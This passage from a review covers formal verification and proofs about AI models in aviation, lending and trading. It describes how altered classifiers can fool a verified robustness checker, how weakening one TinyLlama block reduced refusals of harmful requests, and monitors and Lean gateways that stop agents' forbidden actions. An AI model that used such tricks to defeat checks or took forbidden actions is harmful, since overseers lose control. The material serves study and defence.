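A checker that uses exact fractions removes rounding errors from the proof, but not from the network in the aircraft. Most proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.1 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.125 instead of 0.1.

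Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether this matters for a different property, called robustness. An image classifier is robust for an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε. There is a quick test for this. Let *m* be the gap between the classifier's highest score and another score, and let *L* be a limit on how much the gap can change per unit of distance. The answer can't change if, for every other score,

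*m* > *L* × ε

Tobler and colleagues had built and formally verified a program that applies this test in exact fractions, but they assumed without proof that the classifier does not round. Because *L* usually overestimates how fast the gap can shrink, one might expect the test to leave enough room for rounding errors.

Murray found counterexamples for all three classifiers on which Tobler and colleagues had tested their program. These first counterexamples had little practical importance because the distances were at most about two millionths. A search at normally used distances found no counterexample for any certified test image.

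The result was different when Murray altered the classifiers as an attacker might. In a classifier of handwritten digits, he added one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. The altered classifier labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the classifier labelled differently. With similar changes, he refuted 204 certificates for a classifier of clothing and 370 for one of small photographs.

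Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the distance ε and requiring a correspondingly larger gap. The new test rejects every certificate that his counterexamples refuted. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few valid certificates, except on the photographs. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is a separate, unverified Python implementation, so users have to trust that it matches the theory.

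Rounding is one of several reasons the network in a proof can differ from the one in use. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change something, such as the order of the inputs or how the software treats the edges of an image, so the proof may not apply to the network in use.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this by defining the network once, in Lean. Software can interpret that definition using real numbers for a proof, 32-bit arithmetic to run the network, or intervals to calculate bounds. Other verifiers can still search for proofs, but TorchLean checks their certificates against the shared definition, much as Lean's kernel checks the results of tactics. An important gap is that fast execution relies on unverified code for graphics processors, which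 TorchLean treats as an explicit assumption. An operator would also need an attestation that the aircraft runs the network in the definition.

### Whether the properties describe safe flight

Even a correct proof about the right network establishes only the property that someone specified. The ACAS Xu properties cover small parts of what can happen in the air. The one about an intruder straight ahead restricts the network's advice only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying fast.

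The properties also concern a single piece of advice, while avoiding a collision usually takes several in sequence. As the aircraft turns, the distance and directions change, and a different one of the 45 networks may take over. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still switch between left and right until the aircraft collide. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers both the network and a model of how the two aircraft move. Some tools, including the competition entrant CORA, attempt such proofs. They have to make further assumptions about how quickly the aircraft follows the advice and what the intruder does.

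The five inputs are assumptions too, like the income in the bank's certificate. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network's advice may be dangerous even though the certificate is still valid.

A failed property does not necessarily mean that the network is dangerous either. Many of the counterexamples in the original study violated the second property in the list above. In these cases, the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst score although the intruder is far away and slow, so the aircraft makes a turn it probably doesn't need. A verifier can find such cases, but an engineer who knows about flying has to decide whether the network is defective or the property is too strict.

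### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators already accept proofs about conventional aircraft software. Under the industry standard DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests. A neural network doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements.

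The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an approach it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers for evidence about the whole process of building a model. They have to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, that the model performs well on new data, and that it remains stable when its inputs change slightly. They also have to show that converting the model for the aircraft's hardware preserves these properties, because the network that runs on the aircraft may differ from the one that was verified. Formal verification is one way to provide part of this evidence.

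The concept paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration plans to start with lower-risk uses and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. A proof about a network's weights suits only the fixed kind, since any change to the weights would require a new proof.

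Manufacturers are trying out verifiers on this kind of evidence. According to Ladner and colleagues, Collins Aerospace contributed the competition's networks for predicting a component's remaining life. The company regards correctness and robustness checks as crucial to showing that a network has no unintended functions. Some of the properties require small sensor errors to have only a limited effect on the prediction. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction when the data change, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers returned answers to all 62 questions.

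EASA gives explanations a separate role, which depends on who needs them. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how a model behaves and to reconstruct what happened after an incident. Pilots and other users need information they can act on while the system is running. For collision avoidance, that information has to be very short, because the pilot may have only seconds to respond. EASA also recognises that it may not be possible to explain a model sufficiently, and expects developers to reduce the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the model or limiting what it can do.

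This division of work is sensible because a pilot can't check a Farkas certificate in flight, and a clear message about an intruder doesn't show that the network will give good advice in the next encounter. An investigator may need both a proof about the network and a record of the inputs it received.

### Larger models

The verifiers in the competition are still far from handling language models, which are transformers with billions of parameters. The competition's image-classifying transformers have fewer than 80,000. For larger models, a proof may have to rely on an understanding of how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this understanding by working out which algorithm a network's weights implement.

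Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved a minimum accuracy for each. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the list.

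A proof can be shorter if it uses the model's mechanism. The transformer learns to pay more attention to larger numbers and to copy the number that receives the most attention. Instead of trying every list, a proof can calculate the most attention that could go to a wrong number and how much this could affect the answer. In a comparison of 102 proof strategies of this general kind, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave stronger guarantees.

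In these proofs the explanation is part of the certificate, so the proof also tests the explanation. If the transformer found the largest number in some other way, a proof based on attention and copying would give a poor guarantee of accuracy or none, even though the explanation might still convince a reader.

The main obstacle was noise. Even when researchers understand a network's main mechanism, the weights deviate from it in many small ways with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to bound each deviation by its worst case and add up the bounds, even though the deviations mostly cancel in practice.

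In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking the proof was about three times as fast as trying every input. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same networks, which revealed that those explanations were incomplete.

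*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with real language models of up to about three billion parameters, but establishes much less. A transformer is a series of blocks. BlockCert makes a copy of each block in a simpler program, runs the original and the copy on a set of prompts, and records how much they differ. The certificate contains these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the test. In TinyLlama, a model with 22 blocks, the complete copy predicted text almost exactly as well as the original on ten test prompts.

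Andric states that these certificates are repeatable measurements on particular prompts and do not cover other inputs. They also do not explain the mechanism, because the copies use the original weights and structure. The small differences come only from how the two programs calculate.

BlockCert does include a theorem for all inputs, which Andric proved in Lean. Let ε*ᵢ* be the largest possible error of the copy of block *i*, and let *Lⱼ* limit how much block *j* can magnify a difference in its input. Then

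total error ≤ Σ ε*ᵢ* × (the product of *Lⱼ* over all later blocks *j*)

The theorem requires ε*ᵢ* to hold for every input, but BlockCert measures it only on the prompts. The values of *Lⱼ* are also too large to be useful. The largest error measured in the first block was about 0.002. One later block has an *Lⱼ* of about 210,000, so under the theorem that block alone could increase the error to about 420, and there are 20 other later blocks. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the copied model was about 2.1.

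A further experiment shows how conservative these limits are. Andric weakened part of one block, which made TinyLlama refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none. The change altered that block's output by up to 4.3 and the model's final internal state by up to 42, so the later blocks magnified it about tenfold. Proving a limit close to this for every input would require knowing why the later blocks magnify differences so little, which BlockCert does not show.

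## Proving a credit model fair without showing the model

Anyone who checks a proof about a collision avoidance network needs to see the network. A lender usually treats its credit model as a trade secret, and publishing the weights could also reveal information about the people in its training data. EU law lets an authority or court examine such a model in confidence, but the applicant then has to trust whoever examined it. Cryptography lets a lender prove facts about its model to anyone while keeping the model secret.

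### Why publishing the code is not enough

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold an operator to account. It isn't sufficient because few people can read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. For a trained model, the code shows how the model was trained but not the rule it learned. Applicants also couldn't tell whether the lender had used the published program in their case. Publication isn't necessary because an operator can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since tax cheats would avoid the signs of fraud a tax authority looks for if it published them.

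Kroll and colleagues want operators to prove what they call *procedural regularity*. The operator must apply the same rule to everyone and must have fixed that rule before knowing whom it would judge. Each decision must also be reproducible from the rule and the inputs.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the lottery the US State Department uses to grant about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Programming errors also led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the software and applications would have exposed applicants' private data without making the draw repeatable. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department instead publish digitally sealed versions of both and take a random starting number from a public ceremony. It would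 then prove that the sealed software, run on the sealed applications with that number, gives the announced winners.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The digital seal is a *commitment*, a short string computed from a file. It is hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the file from the string, and binding, meaning that whoever made the commitment cannot later produce a different file that fits it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement about the hidden file is true without revealing anything else about the file. If the statement is false, the chance of convincing the checker is negligible.

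For example, suppose a lender's secret rule gives an applicant 4 points for each year in her job and 5 points for each loan she has repaid. To commit to each weight *w*, the lender picks a random number *r* and publishes the remainder when 2^*w* × 3^*r* is divided by 23. If it picks *r* = 7 for the weight 4 and *r* = 4 for the weight 5, it publishes 9 and 16.

An applicant with two years in her job and one repaid loan gets 2 × 4 + 5 = 13 points. The lender sends her this score and the matching combination of its random numbers, 2 × 7 + 4 = 18. She then makes two calculations:

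- from the published commitments, 9² × 16 leaves remainder 8;
- from the score and the number 18, 2¹³ × 3¹⁸ also leaves remainder 8.

The two calculations agree because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the commitments to the weights combine into a commitment to the score. If the lender had claimed a score of 14, the second calculation would have given 16. The applicant has checked her score without seeing either weight. With numbers this small, a dishonest lender could find a false combination that fits, so real systems use numbers far too large for trial and error.

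The applicant still learns from the score that twice the first weight plus the second is 13, and another applicant's score could be enough to work out both weights. A lender would therefore want a more elaborate proof that hides the score and shows only that it is below the cut-off.

For a neural network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Before using the model, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights.
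2. The lender runs the model on an applicant's data and tells her the decision.
3. It sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives this decision for these data.
4. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Everyone checks proofs against the same commitment, so the lender cannot use one model for some customers and another for the rest. In a dispute, a judge can order the lender to reveal the model and confirm that it matches the commitment. Dun & Bradstreet could not have produced such proofs for both CK's very good score and the assessment behind her refusal, because one fixed rule cannot give both results for the same data.

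### A consistent rule can still be unfair

A lender that refused every foreign applicant could prove that it applied that rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept this and state that verifying that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) doubts that technical tools can prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the code. For instance, a hiring model may learn from the ratings of biased supervisors. Kroll and colleagues had suggested hiring some candidates at random to find out whom the model had underrated. Kim answers that this won't help if the same supervisors rate the new recruits, or if harassment at work makes women perform worse. She concludes that someone has to examine how decisions affect different groups in practice.

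Kroll and colleagues also disagree with Kim about the law. They read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision, as limiting what an organisation may do after an audit finds that its algorithm disadvantages a group. Kim reads it as concerning an employer that acted against identifiable people because of race, and argues that organisations remain free to correct an algorithm for future decisions. Reuel and colleagues share her broader concern and warn against relying only on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values.

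### FairProof

A zero-knowledge proof can also be about what the rule does. Kroll and colleagues mention proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system that aims to prove something stronger for small neural networks. They use a definition called local individual fairness. A model *f* is ε-fair to an applicant with data *x* if

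*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* with *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ ε

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between two people's data, leaving out sensitive features such as gender. The model must make the same decision about everyone whose other features are within ε of the applicant's, whatever their gender. The certificate states the value of ε, called the radius, which the lender computes separately for each applicant.

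1. It fixes gender at one of its possible values.
2. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input. The software starts in the applicant's region and works outwards, always taking the nearest unexplored boundary next.
3. It stops at the first boundary where the decision changes and records the distance.
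4. It repeats this for every other value of gender and takes the smallest distance.

Finding the exact distance to a boundary means solving an optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation to prove in zero knowledge. FairProof instead measures the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains the boundary. If the surface is *a* · *z* = *b*, that distance is |*b* − *a* · *x*| / ‖*a*‖, which is never more than the true distance to the boundary.

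For example, let *u* and *v* be an applicant's income and savings, measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose a model approves women if 3*u* + 4*v* is at least 10, and men if it is at least 5. A woman with average income and savings is 10/5 = 2 from the women's cut-off and 5/5 = 1 from the men's. Her radius is the smaller distance, 1, and the model refuses all men and women within it.

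However, the algorithm as printed has a gap. A woman with *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.2 has a total of 7.5. The model refuses her but would approve a man with the same finances, so it isn't fair to her at any radius. Yet the algorithm would give her a radius of 0.5, her distance from both cut-offs, because it never compares the decisions for the two genders. The lender could close the gap by also proving that the model makes the same decision about an applicant for each value of the sensitive feature.

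A small radius doesn't show discrimination either. Even if a model doesn't use gender, anyone close to its cut-off will have a small radius. Yadav and colleagues tested whether the radius distinguishes fair models from unfair ones, and found smaller radii for the unfair ones. But they did not separately measure whether those models discriminated. They produced the "unfair" models by leaving out regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness.

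FairProof reports results on three public datasets, which cover income, credit defaults and loan applications. Its times are averages over 100 people, measured on one processor without parallel computing.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Units in the two hidden layers | Proof time per applicant | Work done in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Gender | 4 and 2 | 3.9 min | 1.7 min |
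| Adult (income) | Gender | 8 and 2 | 3.9 min | 1.3 min |
| Default Credit | Gender | 4 and 2 | 3.5 min | 2.3 min |
| Default Credit | Gender | 2 and 4 | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |
| German Credit | Foreign worker | 4 and 2 | 4.9 min | 3.6 min |
| German Credit | Foreign worker | 2 and 4 | 1.2 min | 0.7 min |

Applicants could check these proofs in seconds, and a proof for the smaller German Credit network was only 43.5 kilobytes. Besides the decision and the radius, the proof leaks only the number of boundaries the software crossed. But the largest network has ten hidden units, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units.

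### Larger models

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this limit with a system called PANDA. It uses CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, to enclose each unit's output between two straight lines. PANDA searches for good lines outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid. To prove that a line stays above an S-shaped unit's curve throughout an interval, it only has to check the two ends and the points in between, at most two, where the curve is exactly as steep as the line.

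Zhong and colleagues compared the two systems on the Adult network with ten hidden units, using a single test.

| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 66 s | 35 s |
| Time to check it | 0.02 s | 1.2 s |
| Size of the proof | 19 KB | 4 MB |

PANDA's main advance is that it can handle larger models. For a digit classifier with 2.9 million parameters, it produced a proof in less than four minutes on average, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. FairProof could not finish a proof even for the smallest digit network, which has 20 units per hidden layer. Four of five attempts ran for more than an hour, and the other used up 512 gigabytes of memory.

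In the experiments, PANDA proved only robustness. To prove FairProof's kind of fairness, a lender would need a proof for each value of the sensitive feature, and the decision would have to be the same in all of them. The timings come from versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the model. Zhong and colleagues estimate that versions that do hide it would take longer by only a small constant factor.

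PANDA also replaces the network's numbers with rounded whole numbers, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the guarantee carries over to the original network. PANDA agreed with CROWN on every case they tried, but given Murray's altered classifiers, this may not reassure anyone who suspects the lender of cheating. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding but is slower and produces much larger proofs.

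Some applicants would get no certificate. CROWN certified only 54 of 100 inputs for a model that rates the risk of medical queries, and 3 of 100 for one that detects text written by robots. For the rest, either the model is not robust or CROWN's bounds are too loose to show that it is.

*FairZK* (2025) handles still larger models by proving a different kind of fairness. It derives a limit on a model's unfairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. A regulator might prefer this kind of result because it covers the whole model, but an applicant can't learn from it whether the model was fair to her.

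### What the applicant still does not know

Like the certificate for the 43% rule, a zero-knowledge proof assumes the applicant's data is correct. The applicant can notice a wrong figure only if she sees it, so the lender should let her see her file even though it hides the model.

The proof also can't establish that the definition of fairness matches discrimination law. FairProof's distance leaves out only the features listed as sensitive. If the model uses postcodes and most people in one postcode belong to an ethnic minority, the model can treat that minority badly without using ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity but not her postcode would leave the decision the same. American lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. FairProof's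 definition is closer to a ban on the first.

Proving that a model meets more definitions of fairness would not remove the problem, because the definitions can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it approves 68 people, of whom 64 (94%) repay. In the second it approves 50, of whom 40 (80%) repay. The model therefore meets a definition that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires approved applicants in each group to repay at the same rate. Kim points out that when groups differ in this way, a model cannot meet all the usual definitions at once. If lenders could choose the definition, they could pick one their model already satisfies, so a legislator or regulator would have to choose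 it.

The certificate also does not explain why the applicant was refused. An applicant told "Your radius is 0.5" has nothing to correct or contest, and that statement would not satisfy the Court of Justice or the American duty to state principal reasons.

But the same cryptography could support a real explanation. FairProof already proves that the committed model gives the stated decision for the applicant's data. A lender could repeat this step with altered data, write "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been €1,720", and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model approves that application. The applicant could then check a readable reason herself, and the lender would not have to show anyone its model. The Court did not require this kind of check by the applicant in CK's case.

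### Audits from outside

An auditor without access to the model can still send it test applications. Suppose she submits 10,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for gender, and both applications in every pair get the same decision. If she drew the pairs at random from the population she cares about, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such pairs would get different decisions. She learns little about people unlike those she tested. The lender might also use one model for her tests and another for its customers. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the model, and proving that each decision came from it, would prevent this.

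Post-hoc explanations are limited evidence of fairness, because a lender can build a model that hides its bias from them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, calling such methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups.

But an audit of real outcomes can uncover harm that a certificate misses. If a lender refuses far more people from one neighbourhood than from others, an auditor can find this in its records even if nobody wrote a specification about neighbourhoods. So Kim's argument for audits holds even if the cryptography works perfectly.

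### Secure hardware

Attestation is a way to show which model a lender used with less computation. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including its operating system, in a *trusted execution environment*. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes how such hardware produces a signed measurement of the program's code and initial state. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the measurement with the expected one.

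An attestation is just as valid when the model is faulty or discriminatory. Duddu and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks each of an AI agent's actions against a list of permitted actions. For legal rules, the monitor uses a language model to judge whether the action complies. The hardware can attest that the language model approved the action, but the approval may be mistaken.

Attestation is faster, adding less than 1% to the running time in KNOX, while PANDA needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as CROWN alone on its larger networks. The drawback is a larger trusted base, which includes the chip's manufacturer. KNOX also does not protect against attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and a lender may own the machine that runs its model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection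 against tampering among the problems that still need research.

They also suggest that such hardware could let auditors evaluate a model without access to its weights. For instance, a lender could load its secret model and an ordinary network verifier into the same protected environment. The attestation would show that this verifier examined this model and reported that a property holds. This would avoid the heavy computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires, but the applicant would have to trust both the chip and the verifier, which may make mistakes.

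## A trading order that must be proved compliant before it is sent

A securities firm has to stop a bad order before it reaches the market, whereas a lender can prove that its model is fair after the model has made a decision. In 2012 a faulty algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which a gateway releases an AI agent's order only if Lean has accepted a proof that the order complies with the firm's rules.

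### What the Market Access Rule requires

The proposal mainly targets Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, including those that let customers trade through them. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost the money, although Rashie and Rashi describe it as a response to failures such as Knight's.

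The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. Among other things, the controls must reject

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, counted "in the aggregate";
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders;
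- orders from anyone who may not trade the security in question.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The thresholds must be "appropriate", but the rule doesn't set them.

When an investment fund trades through a broker, these duties stay with the broker even if the fund runs its own gateway. The broker still needs its own financial controls, whatever the fund has proved about its orders.

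### From an English policy to a proved order

The proposed system works as follows.

1. A compliance officer writes a policy in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital."
2. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the policy into Lean and corrects its translation until Lean accepts the code. In 2025 Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean.
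3. When the trading agent proposes an order, another program intercepts it. The program adds current figures, such as the available capital, and writes a formal statement that the order satisfies the policy.
4. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that statement, the order goes to the market. Otherwise the program blocks the order and records the error.

The firm does not have to trust the trading agent, just as the host in Necula's scheme does not have to trust the code producer. If the agent misreads the market or invents a reason to buy, the gateway still applies the same limit. A language model reviewing the orders might occasionally let a forbidden one through.

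### Two orders that pass singly and break the limit together

Suppose the firm starts the day with $10 million of capital, so that 10% is $1 million. Let *C* be the capital and *v* the value of the proposed order. Aristotle might translate the policy as a limit on each order:

10 × *v* ≤ *C*

The agent proposes to buy $600,000 of shares. Lean accepts the proof, because 10 × 600,000 = 6,000,000 is less than 10,000,000, and the order is sent. An hour later the agent proposes a $700,000 order, which also passes, because 10 × 700,000 = 7,000,000. The firm has now committed $1.3 million, or 13% of its capital.

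If the compliance officer meant to limit the whole day's trading, the formula needs a running total. With *s* for the value of the orders already sent that day, it becomes

10 × (*s* + *v*) ≤ *C*

The $600,000 order still passes, because *s* is 0. The $700,000 order fails, because 10 × (600,000 + 700,000) = 13,000,000.

Lean correctly accepted both orders under the per-order formula. The fault lies in the *formalisation*, the translation of an ordinary rule into a specification. The checker receives only the formula, so it cannot compare it with the officer's sentence or with what she meant. Her sentence allows both readings, so even a perfect translator would have to ask her which one she intended. Rule 15c3-5 is clearer, since its capital thresholds apply "in the aggregate", but Rashie and Rashi omit those words from their summary.

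The firm could discover the fault by trying to prove that the policy never lets approved orders add up to more than 10% of the day's capital. This claim is false for the per-order formula, and the two orders are a counterexample. With the running total, the proof is short, because the total starts at 0 and the gateway approves an order only if the new total is within the limit. But someone has to think of the claim, and a person who thought of it would probably have included a running total already.

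Simpler automatic tests would not reveal the fault. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks whether machine-translated specifications can be satisfied and whether they are trivial. These tests could catch a formula that blocks every order or allows every order. Both formulas above would pass, because each allows some orders and blocks others.

Even the running total can fail if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the agent submits both orders at the same moment and the gateway checks each before recording the other. Then *s* is 0 both times, and both orders pass. The price can also change after the check. Rashie and Rashi's example is a market order for 50,000 shares, which buys at whatever price is available. At $19.90 a share the order is worth $995,000 and passes, but it costs $1,005,000 if the price reaches $20.10 before the trade. The certificate takes the price as an input assumption.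 The firm could avoid this by requiring limit orders, which set a maximum price.

### The claims about certainty and speed

According to Rashie and Rashi, their design provides "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and directly satisfies Rule 15c3-5. This can be true only if the policy in Lean is correct, and they do not report how often Aristotle translates policies correctly. They plan to measure this in a trial phase, in which the system would check orders after the fact and the firm would compare the results with the decisions of human compliance reviewers.

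They expect Lean's error messages to help Aristotle correct itself. In their example, Aristotle confuses strictly decreasing sequences with weakly decreasing ones in a mathematical proof, and Lean rejects the argument because it fails to prove a theorem that is already fixed. When Aristotle translates a policy, however, it writes the statement that later proofs will be about, so Lean has no error to report in the per-order formula.

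Rashie and Rashi acknowledge that the translation step can be misled and that Lean would then approve forbidden actions. They suggest a fixed table that links each business term to one symbol in Lean. The table might keep "capital" from meaning different things in different rules, but it would not supply a missing running total. They also want to run the software in an isolated environment, which they say would contain the damage from a bad proof. Isolation would not stop a wrongly approved order, because the gateway passes approved orders to the market.

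The paper's figure of about 5 microseconds per verification comes from a different system, Amazon's Cedar language for writing access rules. Rashie and Rashi cite an AWS blog post, *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, about Cedar's formal model in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Amazon's engineers proved properties of an executable model, wrote separate production code, and ran both on random inputs to check whether they agreed. The Lean project reports that the model took 5 microseconds per test case and the production code 7. The figure therefore measures how quickly a Lean program can answer an access request, not how long it takes to find or check a proof about a trade.

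A gateway could still be fast, because the firm doesn't need a new proof for every order. It can prove once that a program applies the policy correctly and then run that program on each order. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for AI agents that act through software tools. Lean checks all the proofs when engineers build the policy. The policies can also refer to earlier actions, as the running total requires. LeanGuard records each approved action before carrying it out, so later decisions account for actions that are still under way.

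Rashie and Rashi also label an order "Refuted" whenever the kernel cannot verify that it complies. But failing to prove that an order complies does not prove that it doesn't. The software may have run out of time, or the figure for available capital may be missing. Blocking the order is usually safer in such cases, although it could do harm if the order was meant to reduce the firm's risk. The label would also put a false statement in the audit log. For the 10% limit, the system could instead prove that the order exceeds the limit, by proving that 13,000,000 is greater than 10,000,000. An order would then be proved compliant, proved non-compliant or undecided, and the firm could send undecided orders to a person. LeanGuard similarly distinguishes a false condition from one it cannot evaluate, and blocks the action in both cases.

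The legal argument is weak as well. Rashie and Rashi say that a language model blocking 99.9% of non-compliant trades would fail the requirement of "exclusive control". In context, that phrase concerns whether the broker or its customer controls the safeguards. The rule requires safeguards to be "reasonably designed", a lower standard than certainty. A broker could therefore comply without proofs, or break the rule despite valid proofs if the limit was badly chosen.

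### How accurately software translates rules

Other systems rely on language models for the translation too. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for AI applications, turn a policy written in ordinary language into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. The method produces each rule as a formal expression and as a sentence in ordinary language. A reviewer who can't read SMT-LIB can compare the sentence with the original policy, but has to trust that it matches the formal expression. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) observes that several safeguards intended to be deterministic still use language models to write or apply their rules.

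*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) measures how well laws translated into code work on actual and constructed cases. The system uses GPT-5 to turn each provision into code with three parts: a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for complying with it, and any effect on other provisions, such as an exception. The code refers to a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For each case, a much smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers detailed versions of these questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. The code then computes which provisions the case violates.

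In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but did not disclose the details until October 2021. A language model that simply read the case found the agency compliant because it had disclosed the details. Code-as-Auditor checked separately whether people had been able to see the information at any time, and found a violation.

The researchers tested the system on the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of actual violations that a method finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. A perfect score is 100.

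| Law | Language model asked directly | Best of the other methods tested | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy act | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The Korean cases came from 406 published decisions of the country's privacy regulator. Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations in them, but its F1 score implies that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real. The Korean act has more cross-references and exceptions for its length than the other two laws. Real case files may be even harder to audit, because the system worked from GPT-5's summaries of cases that the regulator had already decided.

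These scores show that code can run without errors and still give many wrong answers about the law. Some of those wrong answers may come from the small model answering questions about the facts wrongly, rather than from errors of translation. In two further tests, on telemarketing rules and US tax law, Code-as-Auditor beat the best general-purpose model by less than two percentage points.

Code-as-Auditor also checks its own translations. One prompt writes the code and another scores it on criteria such as completeness and valid syntax, for up to ten rounds. Without this loop, the generated code did not run. With 14 rounds instead of ten, the F1 score fell by 12.7 points for the GDPR and 16.3 for the Korean act. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can confirm that a provision has been turned into a well-formed procedure, but not that the procedure preserves the law's meaning.

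Correcting the translation by hand seems to work better when the policy is short. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted 45 rules from the written policies of a simulated shop, airline and phone company, and people then reviewed and corrected them. Without LeanGuard, five language models acting as customer service agents in tests carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policy forbids. With it they carried out none, and their task completion rate fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

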